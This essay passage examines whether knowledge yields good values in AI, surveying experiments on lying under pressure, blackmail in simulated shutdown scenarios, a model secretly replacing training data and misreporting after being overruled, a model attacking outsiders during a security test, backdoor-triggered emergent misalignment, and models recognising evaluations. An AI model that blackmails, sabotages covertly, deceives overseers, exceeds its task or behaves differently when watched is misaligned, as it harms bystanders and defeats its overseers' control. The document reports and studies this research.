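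In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning, which manipulates representations, from judgement, which holds them accountable to the world. If his coffee cup seemed to leap two inches into the air, he would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk, rather than believe what he saw. He thinks a system can exercise this kind of judgement only if it cares about the truth and has something at stake.

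It seems a program could doubt that the cup leapt spontaneously even if nothing mattered to the program. Suppose it assigns a prior probability of one in 10²⁰ to a spontaneous leap and one in 10,000 to a jostled desk, and that either would explain what its camera shows equally well. Bayes' rule then makes the jostled desk 10¹⁶ times as probable, so the program rejects the appearance because of its priors.

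Smith's other requirement, which is harder to meet, is that someone with judgement must notice when the categories themselves have failed. A babysitting child who protests after a catastrophe, "But I did everything you said!" has not noticed this. Smith argues that no list of instructions or finite model of the world includes everything that might turn out to matter. The floodgate controller, which represented only two possible losses for the farm, lacked this kind of judgement. Epoch AI found that recent models tend to rely on their first attempts, which is roughly what Haugeland and Smith would expect from a system that doesn't care whether it is right.

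But indifference is only one explanation. Training may reward a model more for finishing a task than for checking its work, and people who care deeply about their theories also defend them too long. AI systems have found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades, apparently with nothing at stake. A machine can evidently discover a great deal without caring, though it may need to care in order to understand in some fuller sense.

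If machines did need stakes of their own, giving them some could be dangerous, because a system that felt threatened by shutdown would have a reason to resist it. It also wouldn't be enough for the machine to care about the truth, as Smith asks, because it could do that without caring about anybody.

### Musk's argument from curiosity

Elon Musk proposed relying on this kind of care when he introduced his company xAI in July 2023. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports him saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". NBC San Diego reports that he preferred this to "trying to explicitly program morality into AI", which he said requires judgement calls. He expected a superintelligent machine to favour people because "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and he thought that all the planets, moons and asteroids in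 the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity.

The argument depends on a terminal value, although it sounds like a version of the knowledge-first view. Musk's machine would value understanding for its own sake and keep people only as a means to it. Unlike Russell's aim of satisfying human preferences, Musk's doesn't include people, so their survival depends on how interesting the machine finds them.

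The machine could rate humanity as more interesting than an asteroid, as Musk does, and still replace it, because people and bare rock are not the only options. It could use the same land and energy for telescopes, particle accelerators or new forms of life that it had designed to be fascinating. If it rated a barren planet at 1, a planet of people at 100 and a planet-sized laboratory at 500, it would build the laboratory.

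The machine's interest in people can also run out. It might get most of the knowledge it seeks from ten thousand people and a good archive, and then have little reason to keep the other eight billion alive.

People also sometimes mistreat what they find interesting. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched hundreds of Black men with syphilis go untreated to learn how the disease progressed. The researchers were curious and wanted true answers. Shin makes a similar point with a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer destroys humanity but keeps five people alive to torture. A curious machine might open a floodgate to learn how a town behaves in a flood, because that would be the quickest way to find out.

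The two qualities Musk names, truth-seeking and curiosity, can even lead a machine to opposite actions. In a Readwise transcript of the talk, he describes seeking truth as trying to minimise the error between what you think is true and what is actually true. A machine that measures its error against whatever exists at the time could reduce that error by making the world easier to predict. An empty town, for example, is easier to predict than a busy one because it has no shoppers who might change their minds. Curiosity would instead be a reason to keep the town busy, because there is more to learn from it. A designer would have to decide how much surprise is worth having, which is another value judgement.

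The proposal has two points in its favour, but neither supports Musk's prediction that curiosity alone would make a machine protect people. A machine that reported the truth even when its makers disliked it would be very useful for discovering what else was wrong with it. And if moral realism is true, a truth-seeking machine might discover that it ought to protect people, though it would still need a motive to do so.

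xAI's chatbot Grok has since behaved badly in public. In May 2025 it repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July it praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI apologised and said that the cause was an update to the software around the language model, not the model itself, which had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users.

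These failures show that a company's stated aim is poor evidence of how its product will behave. They don't refute Musk's argument, which is about a superintelligence that actually aims at truth, because nobody has shown that Grok does. One of the instructions that xAI blamed in July was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. That instruction contained the kind of judgement about how to treat people that Musk had hoped to avoid by making truth the aim.

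## What experiments on language models show about knowledge and values

Grok's posts don't show whether the model lacked some relevant knowledge about people or had it and produced the posts anyway. Experimenters can separate these possibilities by first asking a model what is true, or what would be wrong, when nothing depends on the answer. They then give it a task that is harder to complete if it acts on that answer, and compare its answer with its behavior. If better knowledge tends to bring better conduct, models that answer the questions well should also behave well in the task.

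These experiments use "knowledge" and "values" in a weaker sense than philosophy does. Roughly, a model counts as knowing something if it answers correctly however researchers phrase the question, and as valuing something if it favours that thing across many situations.

### Lying about known facts

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model is lying or mistaken, which a test of accuracy can't do. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The researchers give the model a reason to deny the fact, for instance by having it write publicity for someone who would prefer a different figure. Separately, they ask about the same fact three times neutrally, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.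 The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, so a model that sincerely repeats a false belief counts as inaccurate but honest.

Among the 30 models tested, Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. All three models are now old, so these rates are out of date. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

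The scoring may explain part of this, because a model without a consistent belief can't lie by this definition. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about 40 per cent of the facts and lies about half of them, so that it lies in 20 per cent of the examples. A large model has consistent beliefs about 80 per cent and lies about two in five of those, or 32 per cent of the examples. The large model lies less often when it has a consistent belief, but it gets the worse score. Ren and colleagues did find that larger models held consistent beliefs more often. The negative correlation may therefore exaggerate how much scale harms honesty, but honesty clearly didn't improve with scale as accuracy did.

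The models may also have been only following instructions, since a model told to act as a press officer may write what a press officer would write without aiming to deceive. But whether one calls the fault dishonesty or misplaced obedience, it wasn't ignorance. When the researchers removed the role and asked GPT-4o whether its last reply had been honest, its answer agreed with the benchmark's verdict 83.6 per cent of the time. Adding an instruction to be honest also raised the honesty scores of two small Llama models by about 12 and 9 points, though it taught them no facts.

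### Recognising harm and going on

In a better-known demonstration, published in June 2025, Anthropic gave models from several developers control of email accounts at invented companies. In one scenario, a model has the goal of serving American interests, and the emails show that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and is about to have the model shut down. Models from every major developer tested sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmail or corporate espionage. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic attributes this behavior to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and rules out confusion or error.

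*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes reasoning from the same scenario that shows what Anthropic had in mind. The model wrote that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", added that its primary directive was to serve American interests, and chose blackmail anyway.

Kutasov and colleagues, who later investigated the blackmail, think Claude mostly treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it with the kind of plot it had learned from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If the researchers are right, the model acted on knowledge of how fictional machines behave. Although the harm to Kyle would be the same, that makes the blackmail look less like a malicious decision.

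Models have improved on the original scenario, and Anthropic reports a rate of zero for Claude Opus 4.5, but other failures have appeared. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in simulations with more recent models. For each failure, they asked whether the model had missed the harm or had seen it and continued.

In one simulation, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his startup. It helped him hide a $35,000 payment to himself by leaving it out of a reply to a suspicious investor and deleting the line that recorded it, but refused when he later asked it to rewrite the board minutes to make the payment seem approved. In a related run, it recognised from the start that the figures would mislead investors and declined to send them. In a third, it helped at first, then found stronger evidence of fraud and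 warned the investors without telling the founder. GPT-5.5 could evidently recognise the fraud, but that ability didn't determine what it would do.

Another simulation had almost the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro was working in an AI laboratory that planned to train a model using a procedure that would weaken its ability to report on itself. Gemini had objected out of concern for that model's welfare, but the project leader had overruled it. Gemini secretly replaced the training data with zeros and reported that the procedure had gone normally. It intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs of the simulation and openly in eight more. Of the other eleven models tested, only one intervened covertly, and only once.

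Gemini acted on its moral objection, as internalists about moral motivation would expect, but it did so by deceiving its colleagues. So a close link between moral judgement and action is reassuring only if the judgement is sound and the agent respects other people's right to decide. But the experimenters may have partly supplied Gemini's motive, since it learned of its earlier objections from messages they had written. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking models by these rates, because they ran each model only 20 times and designed the scenarios to bring out failures.

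### The same model asked and at work

The most careful comparison of a model's judgement and conduct followed a real incident. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the episode in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They edited the summary the model used to track its work, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that its target was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

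After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even after all 16 additions, it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The apparent size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

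Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that its target was simulated. For example, it inferred that the target was an AI because the target's files included instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same instructions. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Careless reasoning would presumably have produced some errors in the other direction. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they lack the training details to confirm this.

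If that is right, the drive to finish the task influenced what the model took to be true, as well as outweighing what it knew. A defender of the knowledge-first view can fairly say that a habit of checking inferences would have exposed the mistake about the file. But Mythos 5 could weigh the evidence correctly when asked directly, so it had at least some of the necessary skill and didn't use it while working.

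Järviniemi and colleagues offer the less dramatic explanation that the model's training in good conduct may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. Kutasov and colleagues say something similar about the blackmail. When they trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations, and almost none involved using tools. On this reading, the model misbehaved because its training had taught it to behave well in only one kind of situation, not because its knowledge and values conflicted.

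### Bad conduct that spreads

A model's values can also change when nobody has taught it anything new about right and wrong. Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. Nothing in the examples concerned politics or the treatment of people. Yet the model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

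Two further experiments help explain it. In one, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on the same kind of code did little harm in this case, so the damage seems to come from what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. In the other, the assistant in the examples wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave bad answers to other questions when they included the trigger but mostly ordinary ones otherwise, so it could still give decent answers after the training.

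Later work suggests that learning the narrow task is hard to separate from the broader change in behavior. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various learning schedules to find a model that had learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. When they compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, the change on the training prompts overlapped considerably with the change on unrelated questions. The activity a question produced before fine-tuning also helped predict how badly the model would answer it afterward.

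One explanation is that a pretrained model can write in the voice of many different characters. The easiest way to make insecure code more probable may be to shift the model towards the sort of character who would write it, and that character has opinions on other subjects too. This shift could count as a change of values, since the model behaves worse in many situations. It could also count as a change of belief about who is speaking. These would be different things in a person, but in a language model they may be two descriptions of one adjustment to the weights. The experiments do rule out the idea that the model behaves worse because it knows less.

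### Choices that form a pattern

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and tested whether a single utility function could explain each model's choices. The fit improved as models became more capable. They concluded that these models had increasingly coherent value systems that no developer had deliberately given them.

The model's choices are too consistent to be random. If someone chose at random between every pair of ten outcomes, the chance of getting a consistent ranking would be about one in ten million, and the team's list has 510 outcomes. Something in the model must be ordering them, but it needn't be a value. If a researcher asked a capable model to compare the populations of many pairs of cities, its answers would also form a nearly perfect ranking, and the ranking would become more consistent as the model learned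 more geography. Likewise, a model might answer questions about outcomes by predicting what a thoughtful person would say, or what its developers would like to hear, and greater knowledge would make those predictions steadier.

Another objection is that the researchers require an answer. A person with no view on whether a museum in Lyon should get a new roof before one in Turin will still pick one if required to, and may pick differently if the question mentions Turin first. Averaging over many versions of a question reduces this problem, but the average can look like a mild preference where there is none.

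The obvious test is whether the choices predict anything the model does, and Ren and colleagues began to run it in the MASK study. They added 20 outcomes to the list. Half were honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet with the cash inside, and half were dishonest, such as falsifying a financial report. For each model, they subtracted the average utility of the dishonest acts from that of the honest ones. Models with a larger difference tended to lie less under pressure. The correlation between this difference and lying was about −0.52 over all the examples, and stronger when the team left out facts about which a model had no consistent belief.

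This makes it harder to dismiss the choices as empty talk. But the comparison is between models, and training hard for honesty would probably improve both a model's answers and its conduct, even if neither caused the other. The team also left out models whose choices did not fit a utility function well. Mythos 5 shows that even a model's entirely correct judgment of an attack can be a poor predictor of whether it will attack.

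### Whether reasons work better than examples

The evidence so far mostly supports the view that knowledge doesn't produce good values. The best evidence against it comes from training that gives a model reasons.

Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have in a document it calls a constitution. In it, Anthropic asks Claude, among other things, not to secretly sabotage tasks or deceive the people it works for. Kutasov and colleagues tested ways to teach Claude Sonnet 4 this conduct, using three scenarios that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

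| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Harmful conduct in the three scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples in which an assistant passes up a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples in which it also explains the values behind its choice | about 3% |
| Conversations in which it advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison, because the assistant resists the temptation in both sets of examples. To get replies that included reasons, the researchers gave the model that wrote them an extra instruction, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to object to unjust rules without breaking them. They deleted the instruction before training. Adding the reasons cut the rate far more than the good actions alone had.

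The fourth row is more surprising because those conversations hardly resemble the scenarios in the test. The user has the dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. Training on them achieved a similar rate to training on the largest set of explained examples, with about 1/28 as much text. The model that learned from advice also did better on a broader test of misconduct. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on temptations like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

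Before using the advice for training, the researchers had Claude rewrite each reply to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training. Advice with mediocre reasons therefore did little, but some of the benefit may have come from other improvements in the replies, such as greater thoroughness, rather than from better reasons.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This lowered the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Their experimental models that could recall more of the constitution also behaved better, as the knowledge-first view would predict. But the models had been trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved both recall and behaviour. A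 model also gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so it had learned some of Claude's values as facts about somebody else.

Written principles can also determine what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models different documents before fine-tuning both on the same conversations about cheese. One model's documents explained certain cheese preferences by the value of affordability, and the other's explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model favoured affordability more widely and the second favoured America. The conversations were consistent with both values, and the documents determined which one each model learned.

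OpenAI also trains models on written specifications. In a method it calls deliberative alignment, a model learns to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before it answers. Schoen and colleagues reported in 2025 that training OpenAI's o3 model in this way, with a specification against covert action, reduced its covert actions from 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent.

Not every attempt has worked. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about badly behaved AIs and, separately, on documents about well-behaved ones. The first set made the model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning,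 but their reinforcement learning was itself aimed at preventing harm. OpenAI's was therefore probably the harder test of whether the effect lasts.

A specification can also be unclear. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that set one principle in a specification against another. They found thousands of cases in which the text contradicted itself or allowed several interpretations. They also found that models from different companies prioritized different values. Explaining a principle well doesn't settle what to do when it conflicts with another, unless somebody has worked out which matters more and why.

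The training experiments support a narrower claim than the knowledge-first view makes. Models that learn why an act is wrong seem to behave well in a wider range of situations than models that only see examples of it being avoided. But the reasons came from a document about how Claude should treat people, and writing that document required judgements of value. Better methods of forming beliefs about subjects such as rivers or software did not cause the improvement in conduct.

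### Models that recognise a test

Every figure on conduct here comes from a test, and models increasingly recognise tests. In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. Schoen and colleagues found evidence that awareness of a test causes models to act covertly less often, so part of o3's improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

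The AISI investigation ran into the same difficulty. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent. Anthropic's later models also considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is due to better values and how much to the models getting better at guessing when they are being tested.

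Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89 per cent of runs that the results were fabricated, yet it attempted the attack in 32 per cent. Perhaps it would have held back if it had believed the victim was real. A model may behave worse in a test than outside one if it thinks nobody can get hurt, and better if it thinks somebody is judging its character. Researchers would have to know which of these a model suspected before they could correct for the effect.

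UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of the runs in one test, whether it was being evaluated. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) cites a stricter measure from Anthropic, which uses evidence from inside the model and counts only cases where the awareness was connected to a particular choice. On that measure the figure for Mythos 5.2 was 43 per cent, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

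Researchers know about these suspicions largely from the reasoning that models write out before they act, and that evidence is becoming less dependable too. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. A model that can do that much unwritten reasoning could presumably also recognise a test without mentioning it.

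Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test. If every run counts, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that it would misbehave in no more than about 0.3 per cent of such situations. But suppose that in 960 of those runs the model wrote that it might be in a test. If the researchers exclude those runs because they can't tell what it would have done otherwise, only 40 remain, and the upper limit rises to about 7 per cent. Even that limit assumes that the model had no unwritten suspicions in the remaining runs.
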